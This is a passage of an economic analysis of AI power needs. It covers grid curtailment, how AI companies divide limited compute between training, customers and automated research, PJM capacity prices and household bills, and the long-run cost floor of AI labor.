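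Running inference abroad avoids American queues to connect to the grid, and network delay is rarely a reason not to do it. The main benefit is an earlier connection rather than cheaper power, because electricity is a small part of the cost. A site abroad still needs chips and permits.

Users' laptops and phones already have a power supply. If 100 million laptops each drew 50 watts while running a model, they would use 5 GW without any new data centers. That would still add to the grid's load, some of it at the evening peak.

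On-device models have to be small, though. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 64 billion weights at 4 bits each, while Kimi has a trillion. A laptop also serves only one person, so it can't spread each reading of the weights from memory across many requests. This is partly why the lone agent in Luo and colleagues' tests used 63 times as much energy per output token as a full load of chat requests. Laptop chips draw much less power when idle, so the gap should be smaller for them. On-device models suit short, private tasks such as tidying an email better than long agent jobs.

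### What curtailment costs and what an early start gains

Suppose a one-gigawatt inference site can open now if it agrees to shut down for 0.5 percent of each year, or wait a year for a connection without conditions. The shutdowns would take away about 44 hours of operation a year, while waiting would take away 8,760 hours once. The site would have to operate for 200 years before it lost as much computing to shutdowns as it would have lost to the delay.

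At 20 kWh per workday-equivalent, the early year produces about 436 million workday-equivalents, and the shutdowns in each later year lose about 2.2 million.

The result holds even on much worse terms. If the lost hours are three times as valuable as average ones because they fall on busy afternoons, break-even still takes 67 years. With a complete shutdown in all of the 550 hours a year that Johnson and colleagues project for the South Atlantic region, break-even takes about 16 years, longer than the chips will last.

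The early site's advantage is smaller if the delayed site gets better chips. If those chips do 40 percent more computing per watt, the delayed site catches up in total output about three and a half years after the early one opens, unless the early site upgrades too. A company that has already bought its chips doesn't get this benefit from waiting.

Most AI companies would therefore lose much less from the shutdowns than from a delay that could halve their installed capacity. Meta's 99 percent reliability target already allows twice the hours of outage in this example.

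### How far flexibility can go

Each gigawatt that connects this way uses some of the spare capacity available when demand is low, so the next one faces more curtailment. In the Duke estimates, if each addition bore all the extra curtailment it caused, the 22 GW added between the 0.25 and 0.5 percent curtailment levels would lose about 1.4 percent of their energy, and the 89 GW added between the 1 and 5 percent levels would lose about 11 percent. Households' electric cars and new factories will compete for the same capacity.

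Relying on existing plants also means burning more coal and gas in older, less efficient units. In the model that Johnson and colleagues used, wholesale electricity prices with 150 GW of new load were 28 percent higher with existing plants alone than if developers could build new ones.

If US data centers grow as fast as SemiAnalysis projects and every new site uses spare grid capacity, they would use up 50 GW of it by the end of 2027 and Duke's 126 GW by the middle of 2029. The spare capacity will last longer in practice, because many sites will have their own generators and utilities will build new plants. Curtailment is therefore most useful from 2027 to 2029, when the grid is likely to be tightest.

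At 20 kWh per workday-equivalent, using 40 percent of 50 GW for inference would support 24 million digital workers. This would be a large but one-time gain, compared with an estimated 14 million worldwide at the end of 2025.

The energy available outside peak hours is also limited. The grids in the Duke study have a combined peak of 744 GW and run at about 53 percent of that on average. Even if new data centers raised demand to the existing peak in every hour, they could draw only about 350 GW on average, and the real limit is lower because power plants need maintenance and solar panels produce nothing at night. If AI power capacity kept growing 1.9-fold a year from 30 GW, it would pass 350 GW before the end of 2029.

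## Dividing limited power between training, customers and automated research

A company that has secured power still has to decide how to use it. It can train a better model, serve paying customers, or run its existing models on its own research. All three need much the same chips, so power used for one is unavailable to the others.

A company gets the most from a scarce input when the last unit earns the same in every use. If the last megawatt earns more from customers than from training, the company should move power from training to customers until the returns are equal.

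The revenue from extra training depends on how many copies of the model will run. Suppose a gigawatt of inference brings in $20 billion a year, in line with SemiAnalysis' estimate of tens of billions. Ten megawatts serving customers then bring in $200 million a year. Suppose also that using those ten megawatts for training would let the company charge 1 percent more for its next model. If that model will run on 400 megawatts, the extra training adds only $80 million a year, so the power earns more serving customers. Training becomes the better use if the model will run on two gigawatts, because the same price increase then adds $400 million a year.

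A shortage that limits how many copies a company can run therefore also makes a better model worth less to it.

### Replacing training with inference

A company can also get better work out of a model it already has by spending more inference on each task. The model can reason for longer, or write many answers and keep the best one. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes an equation for how far this can replace training:

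capability = training compute × ι^(1/m)

Training compute is the number of calculations in the largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms. Iota (ι) is the amount of inference the model spends on a task, as a multiple of the usual amount. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes 10^m times as much inference, and GATE puts m at about 1 to 2.

In the paper's example, a developer trains a model with 10^30 calculations and then runs it with 100 times the usual inference. With m = 2, the multiplier is the square root of 100, or 10, so the model performs like one trained with 10^31 calculations. With m = 1, it would perform like one trained with 10^32. A training run of 10^30 calculations is about 10,000 times larger than today's runs, but the same ratios apply to a model trained with 10^26.

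Substitution between training and inference has limits. GATE cites a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, who found that most single techniques shift compute between the two by at most one or two factors of ten, and that combinations rarely shift it by more than a few. Beyond that, only a larger training run will help.

Training mainly expands what GATE calls the extensive margin, the share of economic tasks that AI can do at all. Inference mainly expands the intensive margin, the number of digital workers on each of those tasks. Using more inference per task can also expand the extensive margin, but it leaves fewer digital workers for other tasks. At 5 kWh per workday-equivalent, 12 GW of inference supports 58 million digital workers. If every task needed 100 times as much inference, the same power would support fewer than 600,000.

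A company can easily use 100 times the usual inference compute on a few very hard problems, so it can demonstrate an impressive ability long before it has enough power to sell that ability widely.

The equation also implies a best way to divide a fixed supply of power. Suppose a developer can run E calculations over a model's lifetime and uses T of them for training. If the work requires a fixed level of capability, the inference needed per task falls in proportion to T^m, so

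tasks completed ∝ (E − T) × T^m

This is largest when T = E × m/(m + 1), so training should get half of the computing if m = 1 and two thirds if m = 2. EPRI cites a 2024 analysis by Ege Erdil that also finds roughly equal shares, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that a model's lifetime inference will be comparable to its training.

With the best split, the number of tasks is proportional to E^(m+1). A developer with half the computing would complete a quarter as many tasks if m = 1 and an eighth as many if m = 2, because it would have less computing for inference and need more of it per task. This applies only to developers that plan for the shortage before they train. Once a model exists, halving the power for inference halves the number of tasks completed.

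The formula covers only one model and one level of difficulty, and it leaves out experiments and competition from rivals' newer models. It still explains why a developer might sensibly keep half or more of its computing power from customers, even when customers are waiting.

### How AI companies divide their computing

Companies publish little about this, and the available figures measure different things.

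| Company | Period | What the figure measures | Inference | Training and research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about three years to 2022 | energy | 60% | 40% |
| Facebook | published in 2022 | power capacity | 70% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 2024 | projected spending | 33% | 67% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | chips | 44% | 56% |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | spending | less than a third | most |

EPRI collected the Google and Facebook figures and considers them outdated because they may predate the largest language models. Its figures for OpenAI in 2024 come from a press report of $3 billion for training models, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for "research compute amortization". Epoch AI's 2025 estimate leaves about 620,000 H100-equivalents for training and experiments.

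Most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If the reported $4 billion for training and research is right, more than $2 billion of it went to experiments, and at least $1 billion of that must have been labeled as training.

The newest figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus. The company's computing bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, of which most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). This is better evidence than the press reports about OpenAI, although Anthropic had to estimate the share spent on customers.

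Training and research take up a smaller share of the world's AI computing than of any one leading developer's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably accounted for less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they all used 60 percent of their chips for training and research, that would be less than 30 percent of the world total. Smaller developers also train models, so the worldwide share could be somewhat higher.

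### The power needs of a training run

One training run uses a very small share of the world's AI power. EPRI puts GPT-4's training cluster in early 2023 at 22 megawatts and the cluster for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 in 2025 at around 150 megawatts. It assumes 10 gigawatts of AI power capacity worldwide in 2025, which would make the largest run about 1.5 percent of the total. The share falls to 0.5 percent using Epoch's later estimate of 30 gigawatts for the end of that year.

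The computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, but their power demand has grown more slowly because chips have become more efficient and runs have become longer. EPRI divides 4 by yearly gains of 1.4 in efficiency and 1.26 in duration, which gives 2.27-fold growth in power a year. It expects run length to grow more slowly, so it projects power growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. That would mean 1 to 2 GW for the largest run by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, though it thinks the top of that range is less likely to be achievable.

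EPRI projects more than 100 GW of AI power capacity in 2030, so the largest training run would use at most 4 to 16 percent of it. *AI in 2030* estimates that a leading run now uses about 2.5 percent of installed capacity while it lasts. It expects power demand for frontier AI to grow 2.1-fold a year, compared with 1.6-fold for AI as a whole. At those rates, a leading run's share would reach about 10 percent after five years, which is within the range above.

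EPRI cites a forecast that all the models trained in 2030 could together take about five times as much computing as the largest one. If the largest run draws 4 GW for 200 days, EPRI's figure for its length, training would use an average of about 11 GW over the year. If the largest run draws 16 GW, the average would be about 44 GW. Experiments would need additional power.

Total capacity is growing faster than EPRI assumed and could pass 100 GW by the end of 2027. If it kept growing quickly after that, the largest training run's share of it would be well below EPRI's range.

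The largest training runs may also be growing more slowly than the trend. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. EPRI puts Grok 3, from February 2025, at about 4 × 10^26. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these Claude models had advanced the frontier and that some models used much less than 10^26, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

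An H100's listed speed for training is about 10^15 calculations per second, and EPRI says runs typically reach 30 to 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 calculations would take 33,000 H100s about 100 days and draw roughly 50 MW, or less than 0.2 percent of the world's AI power capacity at the end of 2025. Newer chips would need less power.

Kaplan's statement does not show that power and chips hardly matter for the capability frontier any more, as some readers concluded. A commenter on backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that "most" models leaves room for the largest ones to have used more. The statement also covers only the computing that went into each finished model, and Anthropic's research costs far more than that. At SemiAnalysis' figure of $1.86 an hour for owning a Blackwell chip, a run of 10^26 calculations costs about $65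 million, so ten would cost $650 million. Anthropic spent more than $4.4 billion on computing for research and development in six months. Even if it pays twice SemiAnalysis' figure, most of the money must have gone to something else, mainly experiments and perhaps a few much larger models.

A developer that can't get enough power for a large training run can spread the run over more time. A run planned for 100 days at 4 GW could instead take 400 days at 1 GW. EPRI cites a 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues, who concluded that runs shouldn't last more than 14 or 15 months, because a developer that started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake them. A 400-day run is just within that limit, but the model would come out ten months later than planned.

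### AI working on AI research

AI companies themselves use a growing amount of inference. OpenAI's researchers each use around $600 of tokens a day, or $150,000 over a 250-day working year. At the $17 per workday-equivalent in the price-based model, that buys about 35 workday-equivalents a day. The real number is probably lower, because OpenAI's best models cost more per token than the price used to calculate the $17 figure.

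Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have on the order of 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers. If every employee used $600 of tokens a day, the tokens would cost $1.5 billion a year, about 3 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI alone has committed to spending on computing in 2026. At 20 kWh per workday-equivalent, this use would draw about 300 MW, averaged over the day. Even very heavy use by the staff would therefore take little power from customers.

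AI-led research can grow much larger because it isn't limited by the number of people giving instructions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports Anthropic's estimate that, during one week in July 2026, AI-driven work used about 12 percent of the company's computing for AI research and development, and safety work used about 6 percent. Since most of Anthropic's computing goes to research and development, AI-driven research probably used 6 to 8 percent of the total.

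If OpenAI had given 12 percent of its 620,000 research chips in 2025 to AI agents, the agents would have had about 74,000 H100-equivalents. These would have drawn 100 to 130 MW, about as much as the largest training run of that year. At Epoch's estimate of 15 workday-equivalents per chip per day, they could have run about 1.1 million digital workers. The low end of Epoch's range gives about 60,000, still several times the number of people at all the leading companies combined.

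The comparison with Anthropic is rough because its 12 percent may include experiments that AI agents started as well as the computing used to run the agents. In that case, the 12 percent would support far fewer agents.

Research agents also need chips to test their ideas. If a company used all its research chips to run agents, it would have many proposals and no way to test them, so the rule about the last megawatt also applies to dividing power between agents and experiments. As agents need less computing power to generate ideas, chips for experiments become scarcer relative to ideas, and the last megawatt used for experiments becomes more valuable.

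The main evidence that AI-driven research speeds up AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After studying internal data and interviewing employees for about 11 weeks, METR's staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they credited much of this to AI's own help (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). However, outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

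If the estimate is right, the capabilities of the best AI models depend less on the power used by the largest training run than EPRI's projections suggest, and more on the power available for experiments and research agents. McCandlish thinks progress could speed up as AI takes over more work on algorithms, even without much larger training runs. He also said that computing remains important to AI research.

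Research can also benefit customers later. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, has said that each new generation of models is now about three times cheaper to serve, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a third-party summary of an interview. At that rate, a company that reserves 60 percent of its chips for research could, one generation later, do more work for customers on the other 40 percent than all its chips could have done with the old model.

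### Whether customers or research lose out in a shortage

Many observers expect AI companies to protect research and let customers wait. According to the same third-party summary, Rao said that Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of computing for developing models even if that makes customers harder to serve. The summary's wording deserves some caution, but it fits how the company has behaved. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic capped customers' use during peak hours in spring 2026.

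Anthropic has a strong reason to protect research's share of its electricity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI. If Anthropic believes this, it will treat taking electricity away from research as a threat to its survival.

Protecting research makes a power shortage fall more heavily on customers. Suppose a developer plans to have 2,000 MW next year, with 1,200 MW for research and 800 MW for customers, but a delay leaves it with only 1,000 MW. If it cuts both uses in proportion, customers get 400 MW, half of the planned amount. If it instead keeps 800 MW for research, customers get 200 MW, a loss of three quarters, while research loses only a third.

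This protection costs the developer revenue that could have paid for chips and power later. At $20 billion a year per gigawatt, the 200 MW it moved from customers to research would have brought in $4 billion a year.

Those who expect power to go to customers point to the size of computing bills, which AI companies need customers' money to pay. Anthropic's computing costs reached 58 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, and this spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

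Anthropic has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's estimate, but has only $131 billion on hand. Customers can leave at any time, and Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the commitments could sharply reduce the company's margins if demand slowed. Investors could cover part of the gap, but they would want to see growing sales.

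Competition also makes it harder to keep customers waiting. When Anthropic capped peak use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has signaled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much computing. Deals between companies can also shift power to serving customers. SpaceX, which probably had the fifth-largest supply of computing among the leading developers at the end of 2025, now rents out some of its data center capacity to others, including Anthropic and Google.

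Over a few months, the evidence best fits the view that companies protect research from customer demand. A company can't add much power in that time, so it can protect research only by limiting customers. Over several years, the evidence best fits the view that revenue drives research, because a company's power for research depends on what it earned from customers earlier. Companies can also reduce the conflict by training and serving customers at different times of day. According to a source quoted by Axios, Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, so the same chips can serve customers in the afternoon and train models at night.

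Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in late 2026. Because investors funded it, the company could still spend more on research than on customers in the first half of 2026. A developer with weaker funding would have to give customers a larger share of its computing much sooner.

Governments or an industry agreement could also change the division. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Anthropic proposed measuring how companies allocate computing, partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift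 under such an agreement.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job their chips run and publish the totals. Its hypothetical example cuts the share of computing used to improve capabilities from 66 percent to 20 percent and gives customers 51 percent. Anthropic used less than a third of its computing budget for customers in early 2026. If it moved to that split, it could give them at least 50 percent more computing without any new power.

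## Electricity prices and the long-run cost floor of AI labor

AI companies buy electricity in the same markets as households and factories, and AI demand has already raised prices in parts of the United States. The increases are large enough to cause political fights, but they barely change the cost of running a model, because the chips cost far more than the electricity they use.

### Capacity prices in PJM

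The clearest evidence comes from PJM, whose grid serves 67 million people in 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and the District of Columbia. Its customers pay for the electricity they use, for power lines and for capacity. A capacity price is what a power plant's owner receives for promising to be available when demand peaks, whether or not the plant runs.

PJM buys these promises at auction, normally about three years ahead. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and accepts offers starting with the cheapest. Every accepted plant receives the same price, in dollars per megawatt of firm capacity per day. The price stays low when PJM has plenty of plants to choose from, but when it needs nearly all of them, a few extra gigawatts of forecast demand can raise the price of everything it buys.

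That happened in the auction of July 2024, which set prices for June 2025 to May 2026. The price rose ninefold, as the figures in PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) show:

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Capacity bought × price | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | $34 | $2.2 billion | 20.3% |
| 2024/25 | $29 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $270 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% |
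| 2026/27 | $329 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% |

The total for 2028/29 is about $245 per resident, up from $33 four years earlier. Businesses pay much of that, and some buyers had fixed their prices in advance.

Prices have been flat since 2026/27 only because PJM, with the agreement of its states' governors and FERC, capped them. According to PJM's simulations, most of the region would have paid $389 in 2026/27, $530 in 2027/28 and $555 in 2028/29 without the cap. The 2028/29 auction would have cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion, assuming plant owners had made the same offers.

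PJM would have bought only 77 more megawatts for that extra $13.3 billion. It was already accepting nearly every plant on offer, so almost all the money would have gone to plants it was buying from anyway. PJM (2026) reported that the July 2026 auction brought in just 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, and that total capacity fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement.

Higher prices could attract more plants over several years, and PJM acknowledges that a cap can reduce investment. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by New Jersey's utility regulator, gives two other reasons why investors hesitate: nobody knows how fast data centers will grow, and PJM is considering major changes to the market's rules.

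### How much of the increase data centers caused

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimates how much less the auctions would have cost without existing and forecast data centers. Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports that the company attributes $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the July 2026 auction's cost to data centers, and $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent, over the last four auctions. The price cap lowers these estimates because it limits how much extra demand can raise the price.

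SemiAnalysis puts more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros argue that errors in PJM's model of the power system cost its customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis found the errors by reconstructing the model, and it sells access to its own version. The two explanations are compatible, because when supply is this tight, removing either cause would lower the price a lot. The savings therefore can't simply be added together.

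Some of the forecast demand may also never appear. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's electricity customers, objected that PJM's utilities expected 32 GW of new data center load by 2028, about as much as some forecasts for the whole country. At the office's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, building those data centers would cost nearly $1 trillion.

Events have since supported the objection. PJM had planned a special purchase of about 6,800 megawatts to fill its shortfall. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 megawatts, according to Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026).

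PJM has scheduled its next auction for December 9, 2026. Consumer advocates from Maryland and four other states have asked FERC to postpone it, warning that customers could pay billions for speculative data centers (Focal News, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*, 2026). The market monitor also wants a delay, until PJM takes data centers out of the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026). PJM's board wants to go ahead because price caps already apply (Focal News, 2026). The timing matters because PJM is introducing stricter checks on utilities' forecasts and usually finishes its new forecast in February, after the scheduled auction (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030*, 2026).

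### Household bills

Wholesale power in PJM, including energy, capacity, and transmission, cost $67 billion in 2025, 54 percent more than in 2024, according to Utility Dive. Gas prices also rose that year, so data centers didn't cause the whole increase. FirstEnergy, which owns several utilities in the region, told FERC that its customers' bills would rise 11 to 20 percent when the 2025/26 capacity price took effect.

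Nationally the effect has been much smaller. Allianz estimates that data centers add $1.4 billion a year to American households' electricity bills and raise prices by an average of 0.6 percent. More than 40 percent of that $1.4 billion falls on 4.4 million households served by five utilities in Northern Virginia, the Pacific Northwest and Arizona. These households each pay at least $125 extra a year, compared with about $6 elsewhere. At the most exposed utilities, prices rose 24.5 percent between 2020 and 2024, and Allianz attributes 7.8 percentage points of that to data centers. It expects them to add almost 14 more points over 2025 and 2026.

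Growing demand can also make electricity cheaper. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, found in 2025 that inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to fall in the states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024. Allianz finds that prices in the states with the most data centers have risen more slowly than the national average, partly because regulators take time to pass new costs on to customers.

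A utility's power lines and plants cost about the same however much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kWh, so it must charge 10 cents per kWh to cover them. If data centers raise sales to 12 billion kWh and the utility has capacity to spare, the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If serving them requires new plants and lines costing $300 million a year, the charge rises to 10.8 cents. The charge falls for all customers as long as the new plants and lines cost less than $200 million a year.

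The Berkeley finding mostly reflects years when many grids had spare capacity. PJM no longer has any, so the same growth now raises prices there. A data center that curtails its use at the peak needs less new equipment, so its payments can lower the bills of other customers, including households.

### Who pays under the 2026 rules

On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other data center companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from the price increases that data center demand causes. Joseph Bowring, who runs Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep this pledge under PJM's current rules. A single auction sets the price, so a data center that pays its own share in full still raises the price for everyone else.

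Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own power plants, and PJM to hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. Other customers would then not have to pay for plants built for data centers that never open. Severin Borenstein, the Berkeley energy economist, considers the White House's plan unrealistic. He argues that guaranteeing AI companies the power they need adds demand to the wholesale market and so raises prices, as Daneman reports.

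FERC's June 2026 orders to grid operators also cover how customers larger than 50 megawatts pay for network upgrades and transmission, according to the law firm White & Case. Consumer advocates from five states replied that the order for PJM doesn't settle who pays for the upgrades (Howland, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, 2026). In September, FERC approved only part of PJM's special purchase, again because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM delayed the purchase (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026). The Department of Energy urges PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

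Households currently share the cost of capacity for data centers, though an AI company could easily pay all of its own. At $325 per megawatt-day, the capacity price that has caused so much trouble in PJM, a one-gigawatt data center pays about $120 million a year, or 1.35 cents per kWh. That is 0.6 percent of revenue if the site brings in $20 billion a year. At 20 kWh per workday-equivalent, capacity adds 27 cents to the cost of a day's work by AI.

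### Checking the price of electricity

The price-based estimate of energy per workday-equivalent assumed that electricity costs 6 cents per kWh. A one-gigawatt data center's electricity bill is widely quoted as $1.3 billion a year. Running at full load all year, the site would use 8.76 billion kWh, so that bill implies a price of about 15 cents per kWh. At 6 cents, the bill would be about $530 million.

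Some of the difference comes from how a gigawatt is defined. If it covers only the computing equipment, the whole site draws 1.2 to 1.4 GW, and the implied price falls to between 11 and 12 cents per kWh. The rest probably comes from which charges the price includes. Six cents is close to the cost of PJM's wholesale power in 2024, when customers used roughly 800 TWh at a total cost of $43.5 billion. The same calculation for 2025 gives more than 8 cents. Fifteen cents is a little more than a typical American business pays for delivered power.

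A big data center with its own substation should pay less than an ordinary business, so 15 cents per kWh looks high for grid power. But on-site generation can cost more than the grid, and developers in a hurry accept the higher price. A range of 6 to 15 cents covers most cases, so the electricity for a 20 kWh workday-equivalent costs $1.20 to $3.

### What a day of AI work costs

The table breaks down the $17 a customer pays for a workday-equivalent in the price-based model. The last column halves electricity's share of the delivery cost to match SemiAnalysis's figures for Blackwell chips.

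| Part of the price | Original version (20 kWh) | With SemiAnalysis' hardware cost (10 kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at 6 cents per kWh | $1.20 | $0.60 |
| Hardware and other delivery costs | $8.80 | $9.40 |
| Margin, including money for research and staff | $7 | $7 |
| Total | $17 | $17 |

The hardware row is the largest in both versions. By SemiAnalysis' figures, a Blackwell chip costs $1.86 an hour, including electricity, and draws 1.87 kW. Everything except electricity therefore costs about 94 cents for every kWh the chip uses.

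Estimates of construction costs lead to a similar result. Shane Greenstein, a Harvard business professor, said in August 2026 that a 150-megawatt data center can cost $2 billion to $4 billion for the building and $3 billion to $15 billion for the servers and other hardware, as Daneman reports. If the hardware lasts five years and the building 15, these costs come to 56 cents to $2.50 per kWh before interest. The Maryland advocate's $30 billion per gigawatt, spread over five years, comes to 68 cents. Even the lowest of these figures is nine times the price of electricity at 6 cents per kWh.

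Greenstein also said that operating such a site can cost $500 million a year. Electricity would make up $80 million of that at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and about $200 million at 15 cents, so staff, maintenance and other running costs may exceed the power bill.

### The cost floor

The cost floor is the lowest price at which companies can supply AI labor in the long run, when they have to replace old chips and can build new power plants:

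cost floor = energy per workday-equivalent × electricity price + hardware cost

Since a task that takes twice the energy on the same chips also occupies them for about twice as long, the hardware cost is roughly proportional to energy too. With the Blackwell figure, the formula becomes

cost floor = energy per workday-equivalent × (electricity price + $0.94)

| Energy per workday-equivalent | Electricity at 6 cents | Electricity at 20 cents | Hardware | Floor at 6 cents | Floor at 20 cents |
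|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kWh | $1.20 | $4.00 | $18.80 | $20.00 | $22.80 |
| 10 kWh | $0.60 | $2.00 | $9.40 | $10.00 | $11.40 |
| 5 kWh | $0.30 | $1.00 | $4.70 | $5.00 | $5.70 |
| 0.3 kWh | $0.02 | $0.06 | $0.28 | $0.30 | $0.34 |

The median full-time employee in the United States earns around $240 a day. At 20 kWh for a day of AI labor, electricity costs 0.5 percent of that wage at 6 cents per kWh and 1.7 percent at 20 cents. Electricity would have to reach $12 per kWh, 200 times the 6-cent price, to cost as much as the employee. Expensive electricity therefore can't keep AI labor from undercutting people, but a shortage of electricity can, by limiting the number of AI workers.

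The table leaves out failed work, which raises the cost of each accepted workday-equivalent. The cost floor in the 20 kWh row is higher than the $17 that customers pay, which suggests either that 20 kWh is too high for current hardware or that providers sell some work at a loss.

### How far the floor can fall

Better software lowers both the electricity and hardware parts of the floor, because each task takes less electricity and less chip time. If costs kept falling as fast as Google's did in 2025, a $10 floor would drop to about 50 cents in two years for work of the same quality. More efficient chips certainly lower the electricity part, but they lower the hardware part only if their price rises more slowly than their speed.

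Chips are still far from the physical limits of energy efficiency. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that chips built with today's basic transistor technology could eventually do about 200 times as many calculations per joule as the chips of that time. If efficiency has improved by 40 percent a year since then, a 70-fold gain remains, which would take about 13 years at the same pace. If a workday-equivalent of AI labor takes 10 kWh, that gain would reduce it to 0.14 kWh, which costs less than a cent.

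Other kinds of hardware might use even less energy. At room temperature, thermodynamics requires at least 3 × 10^-21 joules to erase one bit of information. An H100 uses around 100 million times that for each 8-bit calculation, although the real gap is smaller because each calculation erases many bits. The human brain shows that a physical system can do a day's thinking on very little energy, since it runs on about 20 watts, or 0.16 kWh in an eight-hour day.

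These limits apply to energy per calculation. A harder task may need many more calculations, and customers may keep choosing larger models, as they have so far. If a workday-equivalent took 100 times as many tokens, a 70-fold gain in chip efficiency wouldn't offset the increase in energy use.

### Why the price can stay above the floor

The floor is a long-run price because it assumes that suppliers can add capacity until competition removes any extra profit. When they can't, buyers bid up the price of the available AI workers until the customers who value the work least drop out. If AI could fully replace an employee who costs $240 a day, a company might pay almost that much for a workday-equivalent that costs $10 to supply.

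The difference is a scarcity rent, income an owner earns beyond the cost of providing an input because that input is in short supply. PJM's capacity market has produced a large one. A plant rated at 1,000 megawatts earned about $11 million from capacity in 2024/25 and will earn $119 million in 2028/29 for the same commitment. Some of the increase may make up for years when prices were too low to cover the plant's costs, but the owner didn't have to build anything to get it.

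The revenue from a gigawatt of AI chips suggests how large the rent could be. At about $1 per kWh for hardware and electricity, running a gigawatt of chips for a year costs $8.8 billion. If the chips earn $20 billion, about $11 billion is left over. Not all of that is rent, because developers use it to pay for research, staff and training the next model. If each workday-equivalent took 20 kWh and sold for the full $240, the same gigawatt would earn $105 billion a year.

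A company with spare chips but no power to run them would pay a great deal for electricity. If inference earns $20 billion per gigawatt-year, each kWh brings in $2.28. Subtracting hardware costs leaves about $1.34, the most the company could pay per kWh without losing money on new chips. If the chips are already paid for, it could pay almost the whole $2.28. Other customers, such as households and aluminum smelters, can't match that, so they cut back long before AI companies do when prices rise.

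Who collects the rent depends on which input is scarce. When chips are scarce, Nvidia and the makers of high-bandwidth memory can raise their prices. Nvidia's gross margin has recently exceeded 70 percent, so the hardware cost of 94 cents per kWh includes a large profit for Nvidia, and stronger competition would lower the floor. When power is scarce, the gain goes to whoever holds a grid connection, a gas turbine or a site that can open early. Utilities often sell electricity at regulated rates, so a data center with a grid connection can keep most of the resulting rent. If only one developer has a good enough model, it can charge more even when chips and power are plentiful.

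High rents encourage companies to build, and as new capacity opens the price should fall back toward the floor. It can fall below the floor for a while, because a provider that has already bought its chips gains by selling any work that brings in more than the electricity and other running costs. If developers build too much, a workday-equivalent that costs $10 to supply in the long run could sell for a dollar or two.

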